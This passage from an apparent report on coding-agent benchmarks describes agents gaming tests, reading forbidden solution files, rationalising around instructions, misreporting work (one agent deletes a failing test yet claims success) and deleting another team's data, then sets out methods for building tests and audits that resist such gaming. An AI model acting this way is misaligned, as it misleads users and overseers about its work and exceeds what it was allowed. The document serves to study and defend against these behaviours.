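|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any vulnerability that allows an unintended solution | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Avoid exploiting a possible information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Don't access solution or test files | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
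| Don't read the contents of `admin` | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

For four of the models, the vaguest instruction roughly halved how often they opened the forbidden files, to between 12% and 25% of runs. Instructions that named the files nearly eliminated the behaviour. Roth and colleagues treat the vague instruction as the realistic case, because someone who knew about the leak would remove it.

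Gemini 3.1 Pro did it more often after the vague warning. In one run, it considered whether using the reference solution would count as exploiting a vulnerability, and decided that reading and applying it was legitimate problem-solving. Under the most specific instruction, GLM-5.2 ran the scripts in the folder and reasoned that the instruction only forbade reading them.

An agent may open the files without intending to deceive anyone. Claude Opus 5 told the user in one of its final reports that it had read the reference solution, and offered to redo the task without it. The monitor would also record an agent that came across the files in a broad search, but it can't detect shortcuts that don't involve the folder.

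Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and had all 1,518 runs audited for cheating. The strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the systems that ran the test.

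Asking an agent to review its own work seems less dependable. In an earlier study included with *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues had models optimise code over 100 steps. They counted a run as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the real objective didn't. When they asked the model to look for signs of gaming after each improvement, the reward hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on GPU kernels but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems.

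The kernel figures probably include a lot of honest work, because they count every kernel that ran faster by itself but didn't speed up whole-model training. That can happen just because the kernel accounted for a small part of the total training time.

### Recent models and real use

The lowest published rates for current models come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, launched the tracker in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which a model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios use 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. These are some of the results from the tracker and, for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from InternetUA's report on it:

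| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan also counts cases where an agent reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or where it crosses a boundary it should respect, and not all of these involve coding or tests. Faisal reports a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. A model could avoid this kind of bad behaviour and still write code that fits the tests too closely.

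The figures also don't carry over to other set-ups. Roth and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on two older benchmarks, ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. All four gamed 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench, but at most 2% of the tasks in EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three, yet gamed the fewest impossible tasks. A model's willingness to force a test to pass seems at least partly separate from its willingness to read a leaked answer.

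Artificial scenarios have the further problem that a model may behave differently if it suspects a test. Records of real work avoid this. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a language model to judge about 8,600 coding sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI systems. The judge looked for overselling, where an agent makes its work sound more complete or certain than it is, and for monitor evasion, where it weakens checks or reviews without permission. Zhang reports the severe cases, meaning that the behaviour was blatant or had serious consequences:

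| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |

In one session, an agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format. It couldn't get one of them to work, deleted it, and reported that it had converted the tests.

These rates don't measure test gaming specifically. An agent that merges code without authorisation counts as evading a monitor, while one that fits its code to a weak test may not be counted. Most sessions probably also gave the agent no particular reason to cheat, so the rates should be lower than in experiments designed to tempt agents to cheat. The rates in the two sets of sessions differ by far more than chance would explain, but the users, projects and models also differed, and any of these could be the cause.

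### Why they do it

The agent may take the tests as a statement of what the user wants. Programmers do this too, especially when the written description is vague. If this were the whole explanation, a clear instruction should stop the gaming, and sometimes it nearly does. GPT-5 almost stopped gaming the contest problems when the prompt told it what to do about faulty tests, and most models left the planted files alone once they knew the files were off limits. Opus 5's open report to the user also fits this explanation.

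But GPT-5 had the same clear instructions on the SWE-bench tasks and still passed more than half of those with contradictory tests. It's also hard to read any specification as asking for an object that equals every string. In the data-table experiment, the description asked for reusable parts in every run, but in one run a GPT agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests it knew that the task and the tests differed.

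Another possibility is that agents stop too soon. They work until the tests pass or they run out of ideas, and then submit what they have. This accounts for most of the gap in *SpecBench*, and for the data-table runs without tests, which missed between 33 and 74 of the 222 behaviours. In one of those runs, Claude considered testing its table in a browser but decided that its simpler tests were enough. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) offers more direct evidence from 300 cases in which agents fell short. In at least 43 of them, a test that failed in grading had also failed the last time it appeared in the agent's own test output, and the agent submitted anyway.

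Stopping early can't explain the table of saved compiler outputs, since Codex already had a real compiler and did extra work to replace it. The timing in the experiment with the planted folder doesn't fit well either. Half of the agents that opened the files after the vague warning did so within the first quarter of the run, whereas Gui describes an honest attempt first and a search once it stalls. This is probably because agents see a folder called `admin` as soon as they list the files, while buried history takes effort to find. So agents probably don't need to be stuck to take a shortcut that's in plain view.

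Giving the agent an option to hand a task back cut GPT-5's rate of gaming from 54% to 9% on the same tasks with the same contradictory tests. The strict prompt had already told the agent to stop if a test was wrong, but the harness kept returning failed submissions and asking for another attempt. Much of GPT-5's gaming in that experiment may have come from having no way to finish honestly. The same option changed Opus 4.1's rate much less, so this doesn't hold for every model.

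Gui attributes these shortcuts to training on tasks that had leaked their answers. Models kept trying the shortcuts even where they couldn't work, as one would expect of a habit. But an agent has to run a search before it can rule it out, and Gui didn't compare models with different training. Models with the same tools behaved differently, which suggests that something about the models matters. It could be leaky training tasks, general ability, or later training that discourages cheating.

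Studies that change the training are better evidence. Zhao and colleagues cite one in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%, and another in which a model was first trained on examples, 1% of which involved cheating, and then cheated heavily during reinforcement learning. Together with Anthropic's experiment on models that learned to cheat on coding tasks, these studies show that training can create a habit of cheating, but not that it did so in any particular commercial model, whose training tasks outsiders can't inspect.

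These explanations also overlap. A model rewarded for passing tests might have learned to treat them as the specification, or to stop as soon as they pass, and in a single run either habit would look like a misunderstanding. Separating the explanations would require training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with leaks and weak tests and one without, then giving both clear instructions and a way to hand the work back. If only the copy trained with leaks and weak tests still gamed the tests, an unclear request could not be the reason.

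## Writing a check that requires the behaviour and accepts every correct solution

People who write tests while looking at a finished solution often check whatever that solution happens to do, so it is safer to write the tests from the task description before a solution exists. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *BackendForge*, for a benchmark in which agents build web services. They completed a base set of 7,250 tests before building their own reference services, so that the tests wouldn't be tailored to one implementation.

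### From a ticket to a set of tests

Take the ticket to limit login attempts to five per minute for each account. A team could turn it into tests in five steps:

1. Describe what a user will notice. Someone who has tried five passwords within a minute can't log in to that account until the minute is over, even with the right password. A class named `RateLimit` isn't part of the description, because no user can tell whether it exists.
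2. Choose where to observe this. The tests should send requests to the running application through the same web server that users go through. A test that calls the Python function `login` directly would miss a limit in the web server's configuration.
3. Write down what must happen, what must not happen and what must stay the same. The application must refuse the sixth attempt. It must not lock out other users or keep the account locked afterwards. A correct password within the limit must still work, and so must everything the project's existing tests cover.
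4. Vary the inputs. The tests should use several accounts, different numbers of wrong passwords, a fresh browser session for each attempt, and different spellings of the same username.
5. Decide which tests the agent may see. It could have the existing tests and the one for the sixth attempt, with the others held out, since agents sometimes build only what the visible tests check. The ticket should still state every requirement that the held-out tests check.

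In outline, the new tests look like this:

```python
def can_log_in(user, password):
    browser = new_browser()
    browser.post("/login", user=user, password=password)
    return browser.get("/account").status == 200

def test_limit():
    wait_for_new_minute()
    for _ in range(5):
        assert not can_log_in("ana", "wrong")
    assert not can_log_in("ana", "anas-password")
    assert not can_log_in("ANA", "anas-password")
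    assert can_log_in("ben", "bens-password")
    sleep(61)
    assert can_log_in("ana", "anas-password")

def test_fifth_attempt():
    wait_for_new_minute()
    for _ in range(4):
        assert not can_log_in("cleo", "wrong")
    assert can_log_in("cleo", "cleos-password")
```

The account page already exists and opens only for someone who has logged in. Each check excludes at least one wrong solution:

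| Check | Wrong solution it excludes |
|---|---|
| Ana's sixth attempt fails | A `RateLimit` class that nothing uses, a new limiter for every request, or a count in a browser cookie |
| `ANA` fails too | A separate count for each spelling of a username |
| Ben can log in | One count for the whole site or for each network address |
| Ana can log in after 61 seconds | A permanent lock after five attempts |
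| Cleo's fifth attempt works | A limit of four attempts |

Ana's sixth login attempt has to use the right password. The old application would also refuse a wrong password, so a test that used one would pass even with no limit on attempts.

The tests wait a real 61 seconds because a fake clock inside Python, though faster, would reject a correct limit that relies on the web server's or database's clock. They start at the beginning of a minute because some limiters reset their counts when a new clock minute begins, and a run that crossed into the next minute would make those limiters fail. If the team wants at most five attempts in any 60 seconds, the ticket should say so, and another test should deliberately cross the minute boundary.

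The application should also run during the test as it does in production. If four worker processes each keep their own count of attempts in memory, an attacker could get up to 20 a minute, and a test against a single process wouldn't reveal the problem.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) offers a useful question to ask about finished tests. Would they accept every correct fix written by competent developers who know the project and have read the ticket, but haven't seen the tests or the original fix?

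For the login limit, a test that requires status code 429 (the standard code for too many requests) would fail this check, because a developer could reasonably show the login page again with a message instead. A test that makes six successful logins would also fail, because the ticket doesn't make clear whether successful logins count towards the limit. The team can settle such details in the ticket or leave them out of the tests.

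### Generated inputs, trusted code and installed packages

Hand-written examples cover only the cases their author thought of. In property-based testing, the author writes a general statement that should hold for every valid input, and a tool generates inputs that might break it. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) cites QuickCheck, which Claessen and Hughes published in 2000 for the language Haskell, and Hypothesis, a similar tool for Python. With Hypothesis, a test for the median function from earlier could be:

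```python
@given(lists(integers(-1000, 1000), min_size=1))
def test_median(xs):
    before = list(xs)
    m = median(xs)
    assert 2 * sum(x <= m for x in xs) >= len(xs)
    assert 2 * sum(x >= m for x in xs) >= len(xs)
    assert xs == before
```

At least half the numbers must be no larger than the median, and at least half must be no smaller. This rule excludes a function that returns the mean and one that always returns 2. The last line excludes a function that reorders the caller's list, a fault the example tests couldn't detect.

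The properties still accept any value between the two middle numbers of an even-length list, so `sorted(xs)[len(xs) // 2]` passes. The old example, `median([1, 2, 3, 10]) == 2.5`, rejects that implementation, so a few examples are worth keeping alongside the properties.

A property-based test can also fail because the test itself is wrong. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) describes AGENTIC-PBT, a prompt that directs a coding agent to write property-based tests for existing Python code. When a test fails, the agent must check whether the failure is reproducible, whether callers can really pass that input, and whether the code claims to have the property. Even with these checks, its developers judged only 28 of 50 sampled alarms to be real bugs. An acceptance test that was wrong that often would be useless, so a person should compare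 each property with the task description before the test is used.

If a trusted implementation exists, the test can compare results directly:

```python
@given(lists(integers(-1000, 1000), min_size=1))
def test_against_standard_library(xs):
    assert median(xs) == statistics.median(xs)
```

This one line catches all the wrong medians, but not the reordered list. `min_size=1` excludes the empty list because the task doesn't define its median. Python's own median function raises an error for an empty list, but another function could reasonably return nothing.

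Comparing new code with the original suits translations, rewrites and faster versions of existing code. Ma and colleagues used this method for the data table. Each test checks that the new version does the same as the original in one respect, and the original passes every test. The task then includes reproducing any bugs in the original, which is fine if the aim is an exact copy.

For the login ticket, the old application is a trusted implementation of everything the limit shouldn't change. The team could send the same requests to both versions, with no more than five attempts per account per minute, and compare the results. They would have to ignore details such as session numbers and times, which differ even between two runs of the same version.

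Tests of a library should use the package that the agent delivers, because features that exist only in a demo are no use to anyone who installs it. For a Python library called `tables`, the harness could run:

```
pip wheel . --no-deps -w /tmp/dist
python -m venv /tmp/clean
/tmp/clean/bin/pip install /tmp/dist/*.whl
/tmp/clean/bin/python /tmp/check/consumer.py
```

These commands build the package, install it in a clean environment and run a small program that the test's author wrote:

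```python
from tables import sort_rows
rows = [{"n": 2}, {"n": 1}]
assert sort_rows(rows, by="n") == [{"n": 1}, {"n": 2}]
```

The program sits outside the project's folder, so it can't pick up the source files by accident. It fails if sorting exists only in a demo or if the agent forgot to include a file in the package. But it works only if the agent has been told to name the function `sort_rows`. Ma and colleagues' hand-written demo pages avoid this problem. Writing one for each submission was feasible for six libraries but wouldn't be for thousands.

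### Tests that reject correct work

Developers write the tests in a pull request to confirm their own change, so the tests can reject other changes that work equally well. OpenAI published an audit in February 2026 of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

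- In 49 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation detail, such as the helper function `get_annotation` in the pylint task.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked functionality that the description didn't mention. One pull request for SymPy fixed three bugs in a function called `nthroot_mod`, but the description covered only one. Models often fixed that bug and then failed the tests for the other two.
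- The other 7 tasks had various other problems.

OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for its model, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the overall rate would be 16.4%. Choosing hard tasks also made the audit unlikely to find weak tests, since a weak test makes a task easier to pass. The rescoring studies found that SWE-bench Verified has many weak tests too.

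OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Pro counted both faults. An automatic filter selected 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of all public tasks), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI based its estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken on these figures.

Weak tests were a minority of the faults. The agent review found them in about 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark), and the engineers considered them the main problem in about 69 (9.4%). Most of the other broken tasks had overly strict tests, or descriptions that were misleading or left out something the tests required.

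*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks and emphasises weak tests more. In a task for the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. The author relied on Claude for much of the analysis, so the individual judgements may be less reliable than the engineers'. But OpenAI's filter drew partly on records of failed attempts, so it may have missed some weak tests.

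Some tests require the wrong behaviour, and making them stricter or looser wouldn't help. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that specifies one space but has a hidden test that requires two. The LessWrong post describes a test for flipt that requires the operator "is not one of" to give the same answer as "is one of", a mistake the developers made when they wrote the tests.

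Aggarwal and Hu used their question to search for overly strict tests automatically. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol the description and tests of each task, and flagged the task if both models predicted that some reasonable correct fix would fail. This flagged 89% of the tasks known to have overly strict tests and 4% of those known to have sound ones. It also flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of its flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

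Agents might fail the flagged tasks only because those tasks are hard. To check, Aggarwal and Hu had Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests and reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the requested change. Of these, 61% passed. But when they made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches on those tasks passed too, and most of the ones they inspected were incomplete fixes. So the 61% probably includes some wrong patches. One loosened test for pylint accepted any absolute path containing the program's name, including `/tmp/pylint`, though nothing in the issue justifies accepting that path.

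A better repair is to find the result that a user would care about and check that. In one Django task, a form for choosing a date crashes if someone submits an enormous year. The human fix returns the text `0-0-0`, which the issue never mentions, and the official test requires exactly that text. According to *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), 13 of 15 submitted patches instead added the new error to the form's existing handling of invalid dates. In outline, the two possible tests are:

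```python
assert widget.value_from_datadict(data, files, name) == "0-0-0"  # official
assert not form.is_valid()                                       # better
```

The second line should accept both kinds of fix, and it still rejects a patch that leaves the crash in place or treats the date as valid.

### Stating the names or testing from outside

If a test calls a function that doesn't exist yet, the agent needs to know the function's name. The test's author can either put the name in the task description or test at a level where internal names don't matter.

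Each of the 200 tasks in *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asks for a new feature in a Python project. The description names the functions to write and gives their inputs, outputs and intended behaviour, as well as where the tests will import them from. When a task requires the agent to write the feature from scratch, the harness installs the agent's code as a library before testing it.

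This makes the descriptions long, averaging 4,818 words compared with 195 in SWE-bench. When the researchers removed the function signatures and import paths, Gemini 3 Pro's success rate fell from 10.0% to 3.3% and GPT-5.1-Codex's from 20.0% to 16.7%. The comparison covered only 30 tasks, so these drops are two tasks and one task.

The effect was larger in SWE-bench Pro, which adds a list of requirements and, where needed, the names that the tests use. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, found that GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 8.2%. They attribute the difference to tests that reject valid solutions with other names or behaviour. That probably explains part of the difference, but the additions also tell the agent more about what to build. For example, one Open Library task names a function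 `stage_from_google_books` and explains when the program should fall back on it, which the agent would otherwise have to work out. Wu and colleagues note that solving the original issue and solving an expanded description are different tasks, and that a benchmark should make clear which one it measures.

Stating names doesn't make a test fair in other respects, because a test can call the right function and still require an unstated value. *FeatureBench* nevertheless claims that its method guarantees that a correct implementation will pass. Aggarwal and Hu flagged more than a third of SWE-bench Pro even though its descriptions include names and requirements. A longer description can also add requirements that no test checks. The LessWrong audit found such requirements in SWE-bench Pro, and an agent can ignore them and still pass.

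*BackendForge* tests the finished service only by sending it web requests, so the agent can organise the code and store the data however it likes. The agent gets a written specification and a file that lists every web address the service must offer, with the data each one accepts and returns. The tests still require specific names, but only those that a user of the service would need anyway. Writing them all down takes work, since the 56 tasks include 2,345 operations.

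The tests can still contain hidden requirements. If a client deletes something that doesn't exist, one service might return code 404 ("not found") and another 204 (success with nothing to return). Both are sensible, so a test may require one only if the specification does. To find more tests, Guo and colleagues had one AI agent propose tests that their reference service failed. Another agent discarded any that the specification didn't support, and a third repaired the reference service. This added 640 tests to the original 7,250. GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 55.4% to 28.6%, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 58.9% to 17.9%.

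Testing from outside is slower because the harness has to start the whole program, and it makes some internal conditions hard to trigger. It is also easy to check too little. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE uses hand-written tests of observable behaviour that don't depend on a specific implementation. Yet most of the wrongly accepted runs that Yao and colleagues found came from DeepSWE.

Some tasks don't change any external behaviour that a test could check. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tried to write formal specifications for 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro but couldn't for 22 of them, because the human patch changed nothing that such a specification could describe. Most of those patches only renamed or moved code. For tasks like these, the task description has to state the new name or location, and a text check can confirm it.

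For most other tasks, the choice can depend on whether anyone outside the project will use the names. Nobody outside the application will call `RateLimit`, so naming it in the ticket would only rule out good alternatives, and the tests can go through the login page instead. But developers who install the data-table library will write its names into their own programs, so the ticket should specify those names and the tests should use them as those developers would.

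## Attacking a check before relying on it

Before relying on a check, a team can run it on work whose quality they already know. An empty patch should fail, and so should functions with empty bodies, code with a deliberate fault, and a patch that a model wrote to be wrong and still pass. The team's own solution should pass, and so should a different correct one. These cases are listed roughly in order of increasing effort, since an empty patch takes only one run of the tests, while someone has to write and verify a second correct solution.

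### Submitting nothing

If a patch that changes nothing passes, the tests don't check for the requested change. For example, suppose the change is to lock an account after five failed logins, and the test enters a wrong password on the sixth attempt. Running the test once on the unchanged application would reveal the flaw, because the application already refuses wrong passwords and the test would pass.

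It helps to look at each test separately. `test_fifth_attempt` should pass on the old application because it checks behaviour that must not change, but `test_limit` has to fail. On a typical SWE-bench task, 51 of the 52 tests pass on the old code, so a harness that scored patches by the share of tests passed would give an empty patch 98%. Partial credit should count only the tests that fail before the change.

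Doing nothing can also be part of the right answer. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer requests, and the harness mostly checks whether the database ends up in the right state. If a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that quits immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty run still passes 5 of 115 retail tasks.

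The fix for a weak check is to require output that only an agent that did the work would produce, such as a reply that refuses a refund for the right reason. Searching the reply for a short string isn't enough. Some τ-bench tasks look for a string like "4", which an agent can supply by returning all the data it has.

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published an audit of eight well-known agent benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that their agent scored 100% or nearly 100% on six of them without solving a single task. The researchers mainly blame poor isolation between the agent and the harness, which stronger tests wouldn't fix. But one of the eight, FieldWorkArena, had a much simpler fault. According to AI Beat (2026), its validator checked that the last message came from the assistant but never checked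 the answer. A trial with an agent that sends one meaningless reply would have caught this. *MultiVerse* (2026) reports such a trial on its own tasks, in which the agent passed 0 of 397.

### Submitting names without content

When the task is to add a new function, every test that calls it fails on the old code because the function doesn't exist, so the no-op trial can't be used to tell a good test from a useless one. The next step is to submit stubs, which have the right names but no implementation.

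In ProgramBench, a benchmark from Meta, agents must rebuild a program they can run but not read. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains that an agent writes the tests, and each test must pass on the real program and fail on a dummy one. A test that passes on both gives credit for no work, so a team should drop it or replace it with a case where the correct output differs from the dummy's.

One stub is rarely enough to test a check. For the login ticket, the team could try a limiter that allows every login attempt and another that refuses every one. The second locks every user out, so it would fail the check that Ben can still log in, but it would pass a suite that only checked whether Ana's sixth attempt fails.

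If a model judge scores the work, an empty submission may be too easy to recognise to test the judge well. *ARE-bench* (2026), which tests agents on research tasks, also gives its judge a fake submission that looks complete but has false content, and this submission has to score clearly below the real runs.

Stubs mostly expose tests that require almost nothing. A median function that always returns 0 fails `assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2`, so this stub doesn't reveal that the test is weak. A function that always returns 2 would pass it.

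### Submitting code with one fault

Mutants come closer to the mistakes that programmers make. Suppose the finished login code counts attempts like this, where `counts` is a dictionary that all requests share:

```python
def allow(user):
    key = (user.lower(), time() // 60)
    counts[key] = counts.get(key, 0) + 1
    return counts[key] <= 5
```

The expression `time() // 60` changes once a minute, which starts a new count. A mutation tool makes many copies of the code and changes one operator, number or condition in each. The login tests should treat these six mutants as follows:

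| Change | Effect | Check that fails |
|---|---|---|
| `<= 5` becomes `<= 6` | Six attempts a minute | Ana's sixth attempt |
| `<= 5` becomes `< 5` | Four attempts a minute | Cleo's fifth attempt |
| `user.lower()` becomes `user` | A separate count for each spelling | `ANA` |
| `user.lower()` becomes `""` | One count for the whole site | Ben's login |
| `// 60` becomes `// 10` | The count resets every ten seconds | None |
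| `<= 5` becomes `< 6` | No change | None |

The mutant that resets every ten seconds would let an attacker try 30 passwords a minute. The tests miss it because they make all their attempts within a few seconds. Adding `sleep(40)` before Ana's sixth attempt would catch it. The correct code would still pass, because `test_limit` first waits for a new clock minute to begin, so all six attempts would fall within that minute.

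Audits have found the same kind of gap in published benchmarks. One scheduling task in WorkArena++, a benchmark of office work, allows at most an hour between consecutive requests. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) tested a schedule with a two-hour gap, which the validator accepted because it enforced a limit of 24 hours.

The last mutant in the table is equivalent to the original, since a whole number is at most 5 exactly when it is below 6. No test can detect it, so it shouldn't count against the tests. Say the tool makes 40 mutants and the tests detect 31. Somebody reads the other nine and finds that four are equivalent. Then

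mutation score = detected / (all − equivalent) = 31 / (40 − 4) = 31/36, or about 86%.

With the equivalent mutants left in, the score would be 31/40, or 77.5%.

The five surviving mutants are more useful than the percentage because each may point to a missing check. But the team should first compare them with the ticket. If one only changes the wording of the error message, a test that detects it would also reject correct solutions that word the message differently.

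A high score reflects only the faults that the tool can make, which are small changes to one particular solution. For example, changing a single operator would not turn this code into a version that keeps separate counts in four worker processes.

The method also works for tasks that aren't about code. *Screen2Bench* (2026) turns screen recordings into browser tasks for agents. To test the checks, it alters a correct sequence of actions by removing one action or choosing the next option in a menu instead of the correct one. The checks must reject each altered sequence. Those that still reach the correct final state don't count, for the same reason that equivalent mutants don't.

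### Asking a model for a wrong patch that passes

A language model can be used to search for incorrect patches that a test suite accepts. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write incorrect patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks and ran them against the official tests. The model had three rounds, and in the later ones it could use the logs of its failed attempts. At least one patch passed on 14 of the tasks, nine of them in the first round. The model calls cost $6.04 in total, so a team could easily afford to do this for its own tests.

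The 28.5% shouldn't be applied to the whole benchmark, because the sample came from only two of its 12 projects, astropy and Django. The evidence that the patches are wrong is also weaker than the evidence that they pass. Rajan ran every patch to confirm that it passed, but counted it as an exploit without separately testing whether it broke a requirement. A model that tries to write a wrong patch can write an unusual but acceptable one instead.

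Rajan also tried 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection for training coding agents, with one patch per task. The tests accepted the patch on four (25%) of the 16 tasks that gave a clear result. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 50%.

When a patch like this passes, someone should look for an input that makes it do something the ticket rules out, and turn that input into a test. If there is no such input, either the patch is correct or the ticket is unclear. If no patch passes, the team has learned only that this model didn't find a gap in this many tries.

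### Gaming or easier tasks?

Rajan then compared the pass rates of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified on the 14 flagged tasks and the other 35. The rates were 25.64 percentage points higher on the flagged tasks, or 14.14 points after adjusting for how difficult human developers had rated each task. Rajan takes this as a sign that wrong patches pass more often on flagged tasks. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't show it, because nobody examined the patches.

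The earlier formula for the pass rate, cs + (1 − c)f, gives two other ways to get the same gap. Suppose the tests accept every correct patch (s = 1):

| | Correct patches (c) | Wrong patches accepted (f) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged tasks | 60% | 5% | 62% |
| Flagged, with weaker tests | 60% | 40% | 76% |
| Flagged, with easier tasks | 75% | 5% | 76% |

In the second row, the agents behave exactly as in the first, but the weaker tests accept more of their honest mistakes. In the third row, the tests are as good as in the first, but the agents solve more of the tasks.

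The third explanation is plausible because of how the tasks were selected. A task was flagged only if Claude wrote a patch that made the failing tests pass, which is probably easier when the real fix is easy too. The developers' ratings correct for only some of this, because they sort tasks into broad bands.

The result is also less certain than it looks. Rajan gives a 95% interval of 11.80 to 16.48 points and notes that 123 of the 134 submissions did better on the flagged tasks. But all of them attempted the same 49 tasks. If 134 students sit the same two exams and one exam is easier, nearly all of them will do better on it, and adding more students won't explain why. If the tasks' pass rates have a standard deviation of 30 points (a guess), the uncertainty from comparing only 14 tasks with 35 is

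30 × √(1/14 + 1/35) ≈ 9.5 points.

That makes the 95% interval roughly 14 ± 19 points, which includes zero.

A better study would check the passing patches in both groups against what each task requires. A higher share of wrong patches among the flagged tasks would show that weak tests had raised the scores. It still wouldn't show gaming, since the agents couldn't see these tests.

### Making sure that correct work still passes

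Every repair adds a test, and the new test can be wrong. Rajan had a model write tests to block the wrong patches on 11 tasks. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch. One of those 65 expected Django's `escape()` to turn HTML codes back into ordinary characters, which is the opposite of what it does.

A model judge that only read the tests had missed these errors and approved the repairs on 10 of the 11 tasks. After Rajan discarded the tests that failed on the reference patch, only 3 of the 11 tasks still had an approved repair. Letting the model try again raised that to 9. The judge still decides whether a new test would catch the wrong patch by reading the test. It would be safer to run the test on that patch as well.

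A test that passes on the reference patch can still require details found only in that patch, so the team also needs a correct solution that takes a different approach. For the login ticket, this could be setting the limit in the web server's configuration. Another developer or agent could write it from the ticket, without seeing the tests or the reference patch. If this solution fails a test, either it is wrong or the test requires something that the ticket doesn't mention.

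*EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in professional engineering software, tested its verifiers on sample solutions that the task writers had already labelled as valid or defective. A second person reviewed the labels. Labelling first is important because it is tempting to decide afterwards that the verifier was right. After repairs, the verifiers accepted all 96 reference solutions in the sample, accepted 85 alternative solutions and rejected 21 empty submissions. The alternatives were less varied than their number suggests, because 80 came from tasks where the agent could use either of two programs, Abaqus or ANSYS.

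### Using what real agents submit

These trials all depend on someone imagining how the work could be wrong. Results from Yao and colleagues suggest that this misses most of the mistakes agents actually make. Their method, TestJack, starts from patches that have already passed.

For each one, an auditing agent sets up three copies of the project, one with the submitted patch, one with the reference patch and one with no patch. The unpatched copy shows which official tests would have passed anyway. The agent then writes tests for requirements that the submitted patch may violate. To find likely violations, it looks for code in the patch that the official tests never execute, and it uses mutants to find behaviour that those tests don't check.

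Rejecting the patches that failed the new tests lowered the success rate on all five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Passing runs rejected | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon | 15 of 28 | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| DeepSWE | 1,240 of 2,848 | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 219 of 751 | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| SkillsBench | 10 of 55 | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 61 of 805 | 80.5% | 74.4% |

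On three of the benchmarks, Yao and colleagues also had an agent write additional tests from the task, the existing tests and the reference patch, without seeing any submissions. These tests caught only 13% of the runs that the full audit rejected. The method from the SWE-ABS study, which also works without submissions and includes mutants, caught 10%. When the researchers added audits of up to three sampled runs per task and reused the resulting tests on the other runs, they caught 72%, at about 15% of the full audit's cost.

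Before using a task, a team could similarly let a few agents attempt it, then audit the patches that pass. A person should check each new test before keeping it, because the reused tests also rejected many runs that the full audit had accepted.

Task descriptions sometimes only imply a requirement. If most models with passing runs skip such a requirement, Yao and colleagues blame the description and don't reject a run for it in their audit. This rule protects agents from unfair tests, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that models may also skip a requirement they recognise, since rewards based on tests give no credit for untested behaviour. If training had taught most models to do this, the rule would excuse all of them.

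### Tests that the agent wrote itself

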